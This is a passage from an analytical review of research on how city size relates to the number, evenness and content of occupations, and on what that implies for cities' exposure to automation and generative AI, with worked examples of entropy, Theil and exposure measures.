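Firms may sort as well. Large plants have more occupations wherever they are, so a city that attracts them will have more kinds of job. This probably partly explains why Tian's estimate fell by more than half after controlling for plant size and other characteristics. Bakker, Garcia-Marin and colleagues (2022) found in *Cities, Heterogeneous Firms, and Trade* that exporting is even more concentrated in larger cities than economic activity as a whole. Many firms there therefore serve distant customers, and the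 size of the local market may have little effect on how they organise their work.

Larger cities would also have more kinds of job by chance alone. Suppose that one worker in 10,000 is a glass blower and that each city's workers are a random sample of the national workforce. A city with 5,000 workers has a 39% chance of having at least one glass blower, while a city with 50,000 has over a 99% chance. If hundreds of occupations were this rare, the larger city would have many that the smaller one lacks, even if nobody gained anything from specialising or chose a city for its jobs.

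Random sampling, however, does not change an occupation's expected share of jobs. Glass blowers would make up one worker in 10,000 on average in cities of both sizes. Duranton and Jayet's comparison of scarce and common occupations therefore also tests random sampling, and the data clearly contradict it. The regular pattern is more convincing than the very small margins of error they report, which treat each worker as an independent draw. If one glassworks hires 20 glass blowers, those hires are not independent. Chance alone also cannot explain why Brazilian plants of similar size have more occupations in larger cities.

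### What would separate the remaining explanations

To separate Smith's argument from the sorting of skilled workers, researchers need a change in local demand that does not come from where those workers choose to live. *Market Size and Trade in Medical Services* (Dingel, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2023) studies this question for American doctors, using data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Big American cities have about 50% more doctors per head than other places, and larger regions produce a greater variety of medical services. This could be because doctors like living in larger places.

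Dingel and colleagues therefore used differences in demand caused by the make-up of the local population. They found that higher local demand raises the quality of care and attracts more patients from other regions. This supports the idea that a larger market itself improves what local specialists can offer. It is less direct evidence about the number of specialists, and medicine may not be typical of other work. A fifth of the Medicare services they studied went to patients from another region, so patients travel for treatment much more than Duranton and Jayet's assumption of closed cities allows.

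To separate the effects of market size and coordination costs, researchers would have to change one and hold the other constant. Tian's broadband study comes closest, because cables make communication cheaper without adding people to a city. It shows that coordination costs probably matter, but not that they matter more than demand, because it has no comparable change in demand.

The best test of sorting would be to follow the same people or firms as they move between small and large cities. If a firm divided its work more finely after moving to a larger city, its own characteristics would be a less likely explanation, although firms that move may differ from those that stay. Duranton and Jayet's data cover a single year, and Tian's broadband sample leaves out plants that moved, so neither can provide this test. Tian's estimate that sorting accounts for half of the effect therefore comes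 from the model rather than from observing firms that moved.

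## Are larger cities more diverse or more specialised?

Frank and colleagues report that larger American cities have more occupations than smaller ones, but that their workers are less equally spread across them. Larger cities therefore look more diverse if researchers measure richness, the number of different occupations, and more specialised if they measure evenness, which is how equally workers are divided among those occupations.

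### Entropy combines richness and evenness

Shannon entropy, a common measure of diversity, responds to both properties. If p is an occupation's share of a city's workers, the entropy is:

H = −(sum of p × ln p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The entropy is 0 if everyone has the same occupation, and it is higher when there are more occupations or their shares are more equal. With n occupations, the maximum is ln n, which a city reaches when every occupation has the same number of workers. Dividing H by this maximum gives normalised entropy, which Frank and colleagues use to rank occupations.

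Two imaginary cities show how the measures can disagree.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of occupations | 2 | 4 |
| Shares of workers | 50%, 50% | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.68 |

City B is more diverse by the first measure because having two extra occupations raises its diversity more than its unequal shares reduce it. It is more specialised by the second because its entropy is only 0.94, while the maximum for four occupations is 1.39.

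Frank and colleagues also use normalised entropy for cities. They compare cities to dice. A fair six-sided die has an entropy of 1.79 and a fair twenty-sided die has 3.00, although both are perfectly even. Normalising gives both a value of 1. They suspect larger cities may have more occupations partly by chance, and that a few workers in otherwise absent occupations may not mean much.

Normalised entropy, however, is very sensitive to those few workers. Suppose City A gains two occupations, each with one worker in a thousand, so that the shares become 49.9%, 49.9%, 0.1% and 0.1%. Entropy rises only from 0.69 to 0.71, but normalised entropy falls from 1 to 0.51 because the maximum possible entropy doubles from ln 2 to ln 4. A city can therefore look much more specialised because it has gained a few very rare occupations.

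### How many occupations a city has

Bettencourt, Samaniego and Youn (2012), in *Professional diversity and the productivity of cities*, counted the occupations in each American metropolitan area and compared the count with total employment. They used the OEWS data, which listed 811 occupations in 2010. Their fitted curve is:

number of occupations = 686 × r ÷ (1 + r), where r = (employment ÷ 148,000)^0.84

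The estimated number of occupations is about 200 in a city with 50,000 workers, 290 in one with 100,000 and 570 in one with a million. The number then grows more slowly, reaching only about 670 at ten million.

Bettencourt and colleagues think the flattening comes from the official list of occupations. A large city already has most of the listed occupations, so any finer division of labour goes unrecorded. To test this, they merged the occupations into broader and broader groups. Each time, the count levelled off at a lower number and a smaller city size. These two values changed together as they would if the real number of occupations had no limit. They conclude that, on an infinitely detailed list, the number of occupations would be proportional to employment to the power 0.84. It would rise by about 79% with each doubling of employment (they give the figure as 85%), and a city with a million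 workers would have several thousand occupations. No real list can confirm this, since the extrapolation depends on ever finer lists continuing a pattern seen at only a few levels of detail.

They also describe larger cities as "more specialized per capita", because these cities have fewer occupations per worker. On their curve, a city with 100,000 workers has one occupation for every 350 workers and a city with a million has one for every 1,750. But almost any city will have fewer occupations per worker as it grows, because the list of occupations is limited. A lower ratio means that more workers share each job title, which is different from having narrower jobs.

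Bettencourt and colleagues explain the exponent by arguing that people who specialise depend on others for the work they no longer do themselves. They assume that each person must be able to reach a fixed number of occupations through direct contacts. The average number of contacts per person rises with population to the power of about 1/6, so the number of occupations per person can fall at the same rate. The total number of occupations then grows with population to the power of about 5/6, or 0.83, which is close to 0.84. However, the fixed number of reachable occupations is an assumption, and the 0.84 describes an ideal list of occupations that does not exist.

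### A growth model that produces a logarithm

Yang, Holehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for function diversity and specialization*, fitted a simpler curve to 422 American metropolitan areas:

number of occupations = 128 × ln(working population) + constant

The fit is close (R² = 0.94) and implies that each doubling of a city's size adds about 89 occupations, whether the city is small or large. Bettencourt and colleagues' curve gives almost the same increase between 50,000 and 100,000 workers, but only about 46 between one and two million. The two curves therefore differ mainly for the largest cities, of which there are few.

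Cities are unusual in that their number of occupations grows with the logarithm of their size, so each doubling of the workforce adds the same number of occupations. In Norwegian companies, American federal agencies and universities, Yang and colleagues found that the number of occupations or academic programmes rises as a power of size, with exponents from 0.46 to 0.57. An agency with twice as many employees as another has about 41% more occupations.

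They explain the difference with a model in which a city gains workers one at a time. Each newcomer either starts an occupation that is new to the city or joins an existing one. The chance of starting a new one is:

p = p₀ ÷ (sum of k^θ over all existing occupations)

Here k is the number of workers in an occupation, p₀ is a constant, and θ (theta) sets how much the size of existing occupations matters. If θ is 0, each occupation adds 1 to the sum, so the sum is the number of occupations. If θ is 1, each occupation adds its number of workers, so the sum is the city's whole workforce.

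Newcomers who do not start a new occupation join an existing one with a probability proportional to k^γ, where k is its number of workers. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how strongly newcomers favour large occupations. An occupation with ten times as many workers as another attracts ten times as many newcomers if γ is 1, but only 6.3 times as many if γ is 0.8.

Yang and colleagues simulated this process to find the values of θ and γ that best reproduced how workers are distributed over occupations in the 20 largest cities. The values clustered tightly around 1 for θ and 0.8 for γ. In the four largest cities, they showed no trend over the years.

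The number of occupations grows with the logarithm of city size because θ is 1, which makes a newcomer's chance of having a new occupation p₀ divided by the number of workers. With p₀ at 128, that chance is about 1 in 780 in a city with 100,000 workers and 1 in 7,800 in a city with a million. Doubling the larger city takes ten times as many newcomers as doubling the smaller one, but each has a tenth of the chance, so both cities gain the same number of occupations. If θ were 0, the number would grow with the square root of city size, which is close to the pattern in federal agencies. When θ is 1, γ affects how evenly workers are spread across occupations but not the number of occupations. A γ below 1 means that large occupations grow proportionally more slowly than small ones.

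Yang and colleagues interpret the high θ as a sign that large occupations in cities hold back new ones, as might happen when a city becomes a hub for one industry. The model gives little support for this, because when θ is 1 the sum equals the total workforce, however it is divided among occupations. A city dominated by one occupation is then as likely to gain a new one as a city of the same size with an even mix.

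The model also treats small cities as early stages of large ones, with nobody leaving and no occupation disappearing. Yang and colleagues use the fitted curve to predict that an average American urban area, growing by 0.71% a year, gains 0.9 occupations a year. This prediction uses differences between cities to forecast how a city changes as it grows, a method that gave wrong results for built-up area and wages.

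### What the counts leave out in small cities

The OEWS data do not list every occupation that exists in a city, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions*. The Bureau checks every estimate for confidentiality before publishing it and keeps the criteria secret, according to its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*. In Bettencourt and colleagues' data, the smallest published figure was 30 workers.

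This cut-off matters much more in small cities. To appear in the data, an occupation must employ 0.06% of workers in a city with 50,000 workers, but only 0.003% in a city with a million.

Suppose every city had the same 800 occupations in the same proportions, and each occupation's share of jobs halved with every 89 places down the ranking from most to least common. About 760 of the occupations would have at least one worker in a city of 50,000 workers, and all 800 would in a city of a million. But if occupations with fewer than 30 workers were left out of the data, only about 330 would be recorded in the smaller city and about 710 in the larger one, even though the job mix was the same. The recorded number would also rise by 89 each time the number of workers doubled, until all 800 were recorded, so a cut-off alone could produce the logarithmic relationship.

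Real job mixes are less regular than this, but the example is plausible. Yang and colleagues report that occupations' shares fall roughly exponentially with rank, in a very similar pattern across cities. Bettencourt and colleagues likewise found that the curves for different cities coincide after adjusting for city size.

Two other rules probably lower the counts in small cities. The Bureau records people who do two jobs under only one of them, usually the more skilled. A small-town carpenter who also makes furniture is counted only as a carpenter, even if nobody else in town makes furniture. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, so a town whose only photographer works for herself appears to have none. A large city is more likely to have a photographer who is an employee.

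Larger cities very likely do have more occupations. Duranton and Jayet compared how common scarce and ordinary occupations are in large and small French cities, rather than counting titles, and found a real difference. But the American counts probably exaggerate the gap, and we can learn little about its cause from the exact shape of the curve.

### Are jobs less evenly spread in larger cities?

Frank and colleagues found that the normalised entropy of jobs falls as total employment rises, which they interpret as greater specialisation. They focus on the direction of the trend because the measure has no units.

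The fall could come partly from how normalised entropy works. In the example of 800 identical occupations, the published figures alone would give an entropy of about 5.56 for the city of 50,000 workers and 5.83 for the city of a million, but normalised values of 0.96 and 0.89. The larger city would look more diverse by the first measure and more specialised by the second, although both cities had the same job mix.

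Bettencourt and colleagues find that occupational diversity rises with city size on raw measures. Entropy increases, and the chance that two randomly chosen workers have the same occupation falls towards an estimated limit of 2.8%. They attribute both changes to rare occupations that are recorded only in larger cities, since the rest of the distribution is nearly the same everywhere.

The fall in the normalised entropy of jobs is therefore weak evidence that workers in large cities are concentrated in fewer occupations. A better test would compare how evenly workers are spread over a fixed list of occupations that nearly every city records. The technical group's rising share (exponent 1.39) is more direct evidence that the job mix changes with city size.

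### How the job mix determines a city's skills

Frank and colleagues also found that the normalised entropy of skills falls with city size. The same objection applies less to this result, because almost every job uses most of the 230 skills. The number of skills, and therefore the maximum entropy, is nearly the same in every city.

A city's skill estimate is the average of its occupations' skill shares, weighted by each occupation's share of the city's jobs. The following example has two occupations and three skills.

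| | Analysis | Communication | Physical work | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.82 |
| Building worker | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.82 |
| City with half its workers in each | 35% | 30% | 35% | 1.00 |
| City with 90% developers | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0.89 |

The city with an even job mix has a wider range of skills than either occupation alone, because each has skills the other lacks. As developers become more dominant, the city's skills become more like theirs. Each percentage point of workers who move from building to software raises the share of analysis in the city's skills by half a point.

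An uneven job mix does not always mean uneven skills. If everyone in a city had the same job, and that job used all three skills equally, the entropy of jobs would be 0 and the normalised entropy of skills would be 1. The evenness of skills depends on how different the common occupations are from each other and how narrow a range of skills each one uses.

Two cities can differ in these estimates only if their job mixes differ. The skill result uses the same employment figures as the job result but weights them differently, so it does not independently confirm the job result.

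### The Theil measure

A city can have a wide range of skills because each worker has a wide range, or because its workers have different narrow ones. Frank and colleagues separate these cases with a version of the Theil index, which compares the skills of the average worker's occupation with those of the whole city:

T = 1 − (average normalised entropy of workers' occupations ÷ normalised entropy of the city's skills)

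T would be 0 if occupations used as broad a mix of skills as the whole city, and 1 if every occupation used a single skill. In the example, the average occupation has an entropy of 0.82 in both cities. T is 0.18 in the city with an even job mix and 0.08 in the city of developers, because that city's overall mix of skills is narrower.

In the American data, T rises with city size while the entropy of the city's skills falls. This can happen only if, as cities get larger, the skills of the average occupation narrow faster than those of the city as a whole. Frank and colleagues describe the rise in T as a growing "proportion of specialized jobs", although T is not a proportion of jobs. The rise shows that larger cities have more workers in occupations with narrow skill profiles.

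The differences must be small. No occupation in the ranking has a normalised entropy below 0.949, so T cannot be much above 0.05 in any city. The direction of the trend may be reliable, but the average worker in a large city does not necessarily have a much narrower job.

### Specialised cities and large cities favour different skills

One result in Frank and colleagues' supplement fits poorly with the idea that large cities are specialised because of the skills they attract. If the idea were right, the skills most typical of large cities should also be most typical of specialised cities. For each skill, they calculated how strongly its importance in a city correlates with the city's size and with its skill entropy. They found no significant relationship between the two sets of correlations, which they call surprising.

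The relationship between city size and specialisation might exist but be too weak to detect. Alternatively, many cities might have uneven skills for reasons unrelated to size, such as a large factory or university. Large cities could then be slightly more specialised on average, but the skills that distinguish specialised cities would be a mixture of those found in large cities and those found in places with one dominant employer.

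The pattern is clearer when skills are grouped more broadly. Analytical and managerial skills are more important in specialised cities, while skills of physical coordination and control are more important in diverse ones. Skills that are common in cities with low exposure to earlier automation are also common in both large and specialised cities. But the skill-by-skill result shows that being large is not the same as being specialised, even in these data. Because of this result, Frank and colleagues looked at the jobs themselves to explain the effect of city size.

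### Which occupations occur together

Richness and evenness do not depend on which occupations a city has. A city could gain ten unrelated occupations or ten that usually occur together, and the count would be the same. Muneepeerakul, Lobo and colleagues (2013), in *Urban Economies and Occupation Space*, measured how strongly pairs of occupations are linked. An occupation counts as a city's speciality if its share of workers there is above its national share. The link between two occupations is:

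link = (share of cities that specialise in both) ÷ (share that specialise in the first × share that specialise in the second) − 1

The link between two occupations is 0 if they are independent, positive if they tend to occur together, and negative if they tend to occur apart. About 31% of the links between 787 American occupations in 2010 were negative. Larger cities tended to specialise in rarer occupations and had fewer negative links among their specialities.

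Shutters, Lobo and colleagues (2018), in *Urban occupational structures as information networks*, then averaged these links over all pairs of occupations present in a city and called the result the density of its occupational network. They calculated it for cities in the United States, Canada, Germany, Australia, Sweden and Portugal. In all six countries, density rises more than proportionally with the number of occupations. The exponents range from 1.17 in Sweden to 2.35 in the United States, so an American city with 10% more occupations has a density about 25% higher. The exponents changed little when the researchers used broader occupational categories for the United States or different city boundaries for Germany.

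Shutters and colleagues interpret this increase in density as a sign that occupations in larger cities exchange more information, but their data contain only employment figures, not records of any exchange. The measure also favours rare occupations. Two occupations have a link of 19 if they are specialities of the same 5% of cities, but only 1 if they are specialities of the same half of cities. Density will therefore tend to rise as a city adds rare occupations that cluster in the same places. Shutters and colleagues name such pairs as one of the two main reasons for the increase, along with a decline in the share of weak and negative links. At most, the result shows that the extra occupations of larger cities tend to come in groups.

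### Roman cities

Some researchers have looked for the same relationships in ancient cities, where modern industry and official job lists cannot explain them. Hanson, Ortman and Lobo (2017), in *Urbanism and the division of labour in the Roman Empire*, proposed a general model that links a settlement's population to the diversity of its functions. Kaše, Heřmánková and Sobotková (2022), in *Division of labor, specialization and diversity in the ancient Roman cities*, searched 136,190 Latin inscriptions from between 50 BCE and 350 CE for 882 occupation names and their spelling variants. They matched the inscriptions to cities and estimated each city's population mainly from its inhabited area.

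Occupations appear more often in inscriptions from cities, especially Rome, than in those from the countryside, and service occupations are concentrated in large cities. Results on whether cities were specialised or diverse were inconclusive. Inscriptions are a poor substitute for a census, because people paid for them partly to display their status. Slaves and freed slaves commissioned more than 60% of the inscriptions in the city of Rome that mention an occupation, and they mostly chose to record the more prestigious jobs.

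## Is the same job more specialised in a larger city?

O*NET's ratings for each occupation are the same everywhere, so an accountant in a small town and one in New York are treated as doing the same work. But the town accountant might keep a shop's books, run its payroll and file its tax returns, while the one in New York only advises investment funds on tax. Tian's count of occupations inside Brazilian factories cannot show such differences either, because two factories with the same job titles may divide the work differently.

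Researchers studying individual jobs in Germany, the United States and the Netherlands find that people in the same occupation do somewhat different work in larger cities. Most of these differences are small compared with those that arise because cities have different mixes of jobs, but for routine manual work the two are about equally large.

### What German workers report

Kok used a 2006 survey in which German workers reported how often each of 58 tasks, skills and working conditions came up in their jobs. These included organising, bookkeeping and working to tight deadlines. The average worker had 18 core tasks, which came up often or always, and about 16 side tasks, which came up occasionally. Kok uses the number of side tasks to measure specialisation.

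In Kok's model, workers get better at a task the more time they spend on it, so their output rises with the square of the time. Suppose a product needs seven tasks and each worker has seven hours. A worker alone spends one hour on each task and makes one product. Seven workers who each do one task make 49 products, or seven per worker. The model therefore predicts that workers in larger cities do fewer tasks and become more skilled at them. It leaves out the cost of coordinating people, which Becker and Murphy consider the real limit on specialisation.

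To test these predictions, Kok compared people in the same job (the same occupation in the same industry) in a sample of 15,670 workers, controlling for education, age, sex and native language. Workers living in places with more than 100,000 inhabitants had fewer side tasks than those in places with under 20,000. The difference was 7% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much workers typically differ), or about 0.4 of a task. Their jobs also required more cognitive skills, such as mathematics and solving new problems. That difference was 8% of a standard deviation, or about one extra skill for every eleven workers.

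Both effects are statistically significant but small, and the two measures overlap. A skill counts towards the cognitive skills if a worker needs it often, but can count as a side task if the worker needs it only sometimes. A job that uses mathematics more often may therefore look both more skilled and more specialised. When Kok removed the overlap, each effect fell to about 5% of a standard deviation but remained statistically significant.

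The survey probably understates the real difference. It has only 58 broad items, so a heart surgeon and a general surgeon could give the same answers. Kok also knew only where people lived, so someone who commuted from a village to Munich would count as a village worker.

Workers in large cities have fewer side tasks in both manufacturing and services, but their jobs clearly require more cognitive skills only in services. Clerks in large cities need more cognitive skills but do not clearly have fewer side tasks, and Kok found neither effect for managers or machine operators. Kok also reports that workers at every level of education have fewer side tasks in large cities, but the table in the 2013 discussion paper does not support this. Its estimates for the two least educated groups are identical to those for manufacturing and services, and its estimates for the other two groups are identical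 to those for the whole sample, which looks like a copying error.

### What American employers ask for

Atalay, Sotelo and Tannenbaum (2024), in *The Geography of Job Tasks*, studied the text of 6.3 million online job advertisements from 2012 to 2017. They assigned each one to a commuting zone, a group of counties that forms a local labour market. They ranked the 722 zones by population and divided them into ten classes with about the same number of workers in each. The top class contains only New York and Los Angeles, while the zones in the bottom class have a median population of about 55,000.

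For each of several kinds of task, they counted the different related words per 1,000 words of each advertisement. The table shows the gaps between the top and bottom classes, in standard deviations.

| Kind of task | Gap across all advertisements | Gap within the same detailed occupation | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | +0.30 | +0.05 | 16% |
| Non-routine interactive | +0.24 | +0.06 | 26% |
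| Routine manual | −0.18 | −0.09 | 53% |

If the scores followed a bell curve, the average advertisement in New York or Los Angeles would ask for more analytic work than about 62% of those in the smallest zones. Among advertisements for the same occupation, that share would be about 52%. The mix of occupations therefore accounts for most of the difference in analytic work, but only about half of the difference in routine manual work.

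These shares depend on the method. In a 2021 draft, Atalay and colleagues instead compared the largest and smallest quarters of the labour market, and separated the effect of different job mixes from the effect of different tasks in the same occupation. Different tasks in the same occupation accounted for 23% of the analytic gap and 35% of the interactive gap, and were the smaller part with either method.

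The researchers also derived tasks from the text of the advertisements. They extracted pairs of a verb and the noun that follows it, such as "assist customers", kept the 500 most common pairs and removed 101 that were not tasks, such as "send resume". Across all occupations, "written communication" and "managing projects" become more common in larger places, while "operating cash register" becomes less common. Within occupations, the pairs that increase most are more varied and include "achieving sales", "ensure safety" and "written skills".

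Mentions of software follow a similar pattern. Job advertisements in the smallest zones mention an average of 0.09 programs from a list of 180, and those in the largest mention about 0.15 more. Only about 12% of this gap remains when comparing jobs in the same detailed occupation, and that remainder appears only in jobs that require a degree.

### Are the advertised jobs narrower?

Atalay and colleagues measured specialisation by comparing the tasks in pairs of advertisements. The difference is 0 if two advertisements list the same tasks, 1 if they share none, and 0.5 if each lists four tasks and they share two. The average difference between advertisements for the same kind of work is about 1.3 standard deviations higher in the largest zones than in the smallest. This figure can't be compared directly with the gaps in the table, because it describes how groups of advertisements vary rather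 than single ones.

The result fits the idea that workers in large cities divide labour more finely, but there are two other possible explanations. First, the measure reflects how much jobs differ from each other, not how narrow each one is. Two accountants with equally broad but different duties would also score highly. Second, the comparison uses only about 110 broad occupational groups, so that each has enough advertisements. A large city may have more kinds of occupation within each group, which would raise the score even if the occupations themselves were the same.

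They also found that jobs within the same firm differ more in larger places. They describe this pattern as stronger in firms that serve local customers, as Smith's argument about market size predicts. However, their estimates of how fast specialisation rises with population are 0.174 for local firms and 0.164 for the others, a difference within the margin of error.

A job advertisement describes the person an employer hopes to hire, and the work that person ends up doing may differ from the description. Atalay and colleagues checked their sample of advertisements for other distortions. Its mix of industries was similar to that in the official survey of vacancies, and people in large and small places were about equally likely to look for work online. When the researchers gave each occupation a single national score based on the advertisements, the differences between cities closely matched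 those calculated from O*NET.

These checks cannot show whether employers in large cities describe the same job differently from employers in smaller ones. A company with a recruitment department might ask for "written communication" where a small shop would assume applicants have that skill.

### Longer lists of skills in Dutch vacancies

In their working paper *Does it take extra skills to work in a large city?*, Rouwendal and Koster analysed about 2 million Dutch vacancies from 2018. They counted the skills in each, using a list of about 8,000, and compared vacancies in the same occupation. They measured city size by the population density of the municipality.

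Vacancies in the most urban municipalities list 6.9 skills on average and those in the most rural list 5.1. Most of this gap comes from differences in occupations, education and employers. After controlling for these, an extra 1,000 people per square kilometre is associated with only 0.06 more skills, or about 0.3 for a difference of 5,000. Vacancies in denser places also spread their skills slightly more evenly over four categories: professional, social, computer and language skills.

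This seems to contradict Kok, who found that workers in larger places have fewer side tasks, but both could be true if workers in large cities do fewer things and need more skills for each. Rouwendal and Koster take this view and treat longer lists of skills as a sign of more complex work.

The lists could also be longer for other reasons. Employers in large cities have more applicants to choose from, so they can ask for more. Rouwendal and Koster had no data on applicants and used the number of vacancies per job instead, which is a weak substitute. They also did not control for the length of the advertisement, and Atalay and colleagues found that American advertisements are longer in larger places.

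The effect is largest in routine manual jobs, at 0.087 skills per 1,000 people, compared with 0.047 in non-routine analytic jobs. Rouwendal and Koster suggest that urban employers might demand more in jobs that automation threatens, but do not test this.

### Pay and the sorting of workers

Pay offers another way to check whether work in larger cities is different. Koster and Ozgen (2021), in *Cities and tasks*, followed up the common finding that workers in larger cities earn more. They used O*NET ratings to score how routine each occupation is, and measured density by the number of jobs people could reach from home in a normal commute. (This is Hans Koster, not the Sierdjan Koster who worked with Rouwendal.)

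In non-routine jobs, the elasticity of pay with respect to density is about 0.15, so pay is about 11% higher where twice as many jobs are within reach. In routine jobs, the elasticity is essentially zero. The pattern holds among people with and without a high level of education. To reduce the risk that the results reflect high pay attracting people, rather than density raising pay, the estimates use job density in 1909 to predict density today.

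This result gives some reason to doubt that the longer Dutch lists are a sign of more complex routine work. If routine manual jobs in dense places required much more skill, employers would probably have to pay more for it. But the result is not direct evidence of differences within occupations, because every worker in an occupation has the same routine score. The two studies also classify jobs and measure density differently.

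Atalay and colleagues found that full-time workers in New York and Los Angeles earn about 32% more than workers in the same occupational group in the smallest zones. Differences in interactive tasks, software and specialisation account for about a fifth of this gap, and most of that fifth comes from specialisation. Specialisation is linked to pay in white-collar occupations but not in blue-collar ones.

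All these differences could arise because people with more ability choose to live in large cities. A talented lawyer might get complex cases anywhere but prefer Chicago. Kok could control only for education and a few personal characteristics, and concludes that this sorting may explain part of the results. Koster and Ozgen compared siblings, who share much of their family background. The estimates were similar, but too imprecise to settle the question.

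Atalay and colleagues reply that employers ask for these tasks in their advertisements, so any sorting is at least partly a response to the jobs on offer. This is reasonable, but employers may also write advertisements to suit the workers they expect to find.

The sorting of talented workers into larger cities matters less for exposure to automation than for pay. If a lawyer in Chicago spends more time on complex cases than one in a smaller city, a technology affects that work in the same way whether the difference is due to the city or the lawyer's talent.

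### What national exposure scores miss

Estimates of city exposure usually rely on national scores for occupations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* notes that scores based on O*NET's task data cause problems in countries where occupations are different, and the same problems can arise between cities. Even a recent index, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), starts from O*NET's single national list of 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks.

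Suppose machine operators have an exposure score of 0.6 for some technology and managers have a score of 0.3. A small city with 60% operators and 40% managers has an exposure of 0.48, and a large city with the opposite mix has 0.42. If operators do different tasks in the two cities, and their true scores are 0.65 in the small city and 0.55 in the large one, the cities' exposures are 0.51 and 0.40. The gap is then 0.11 instead of 0.06.

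None of the German, American or Dutch studies calculated city exposure in this way, so the conclusions here are inferences from their results. For machines that do routine manual work, national scores probably make large cities look more exposed than they are, and small cities less. The error could be considerable, since about half of the American gap in routine manual tasks lies within occupations. For software that does routine office work, such as record-keeping, the error is probably much smaller, because Atalay and colleagues found that these tasks hardly vary with city size within occupations.

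For generative AI, national scores might instead underestimate the exposure of large cities. Within the same occupation, analytic work, writing and software use are more common in larger cities, and language models can help with all three. But these differences are small, and some other tasks that are more common there, such as ensuring safety, are less obviously exposed. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) finds that graduates rank about 25 percentile points higher in exposure to AI than people with only secondary education, and that occupation accounts for nearly all of that gap. This comparison is by education rather than city size, but it suggests that a worker's occupation usually matters more than individual differences.

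Researchers could test both inferences by rating the tasks in job advertisements separately for each city, but they would need to distinguish real differences in work from differences in wording.

Finer division of labour could also change how exposure is spread among workers without changing the average. Suppose two workers in a town each spend half their time on paperwork that AI could do and half on client visits that it could not, so each has an exposure of 0.5. In a large city, one worker might do all the paperwork and the other all the visits. The average would still be 0.5, but AI could do all of one worker's tasks and none of the other's.

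## Were small cities more exposed to earlier automation?

Small cities were slightly more exposed to automation, according to the best-known forecasts of the 2010s. Frank and colleagues estimated an exposure of 0.65 for the 50 smallest American cities taken together and 0.60 for the 50 largest. They used the scores that Frey and Osborne (2013) gave to 702 occupations in *The Future of Employment*. These scores are predictions of what machines would soon be able to do, not counts of jobs that machines had already taken over.

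### How Frey and Osborne scored occupations

Firms had hardly begun to adopt the new technology, so Frey and Osborne could not estimate its effects from past employment and relied on expert judgement instead. With a group of machine learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They labelled an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. They also considered whether simplifying a task would let a machine do it.

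To score all 702 occupations, they looked for abilities that machines lacked. They settled on three and represented them with nine O*NET ratings:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions
- creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others

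For nearly all of these, they used the level of ability an occupation requires rather than the ability's importance, because O*NET illustrates the levels with concrete tasks. For example, screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly takes a medium level, and open-heart surgery takes a high one.

They then trained a classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples, on the 70 labelled occupations. It uses an occupation's nine ratings to estimate the probability that the occupation is automatable, and this probability is the occupation's score. To test the method, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and used it to predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 different splits. An occupation labelled automatable scored higher than one labelled non-automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that their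 judgements followed a consistent pattern in the ratings, but not that they were right about the future.

The following table gives the average level (from 0 to 100) of some of the abilities for occupations with low, medium and high scores.

| Ability | Score below 0.3 | Score from 0.3 to 0.7 | Score above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
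| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |

Occupations with low automation scores need much more originality and social skill than the rest, but less manual dexterity, even though Frey and Osborne chose dexterity as something machines lacked. So occupations mostly get low scores for being creative or social. Lawyers have a low score and paralegals a high one, and scores fall steeply as pay and education rise. Large cities were likely to be rated as less exposed because managers, lawyers and software developers make up a larger share of their workers.

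### From occupations to cities

Frank and colleagues calculate a city's exposure as:

exposure = sum over occupations of (score × share of the city's workers)

By this measure, most American cities have an exposure between 0.5 and 0.75. This looks alarming next to Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of American jobs are at high risk. Frank and colleagues remark only that the earlier estimate used national statistics, but geography cannot be the main reason for the difference, because even the 50 largest cities, which have a large share of the country's jobs, have an exposure of 0.60.

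The two figures differ mainly because Frey and Osborne counted the jobs in occupations with a score above 0.7, while Frank and colleagues averaged the scores of all jobs. If every job in a city scored 0.6, the city's exposure would be 60%, but none of its jobs would be at high risk. If half of the jobs scored 0.8 and the other half 0.4, exposure would still be 60%, but half of the jobs would be at high risk.

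Average exposure can also exceed the share of jobs at high risk in national figures. Frey and Osborne classed 47% of jobs as high risk, 19% as medium and 33% as low. If typical scores in these categories were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average would be about 0.55, well above 0.47, because medium- and low-risk jobs also add to it. An exposure of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of a city's jobs are likely to disappear.

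### How much exposure falls with city size

Exposure falls by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in a city's total employment, or about one point for each doubling. The correlation between exposure and the logarithm of employment is −0.53, so city size accounts for 28% of the variation between cities.

Cities of similar size can differ a great deal in exposure. In the supplement to their preprint, Frank and colleagues report an exposure of 0.54 for Boston and 0.68 for Las Vegas, two large cities. On the fitted line relating exposure to city size, one city would have to be more than 20,000 times as large as another to produce that 14-point gap. Besides Boston, the least exposed cities include Boulder, which has many technology firms and research institutes. Places that depend on tourism or farming, such as Myrtle Beach and Napa, are among the most exposed.

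Small cities are more exposed per worker, but most of the exposed workers live in large ones. The expected number of affected workers is proportional to total employment raised to the power 0.978, so a city with ten times the employment has about 9.5 times as many affected workers.

### Scores for tasks instead of occupations

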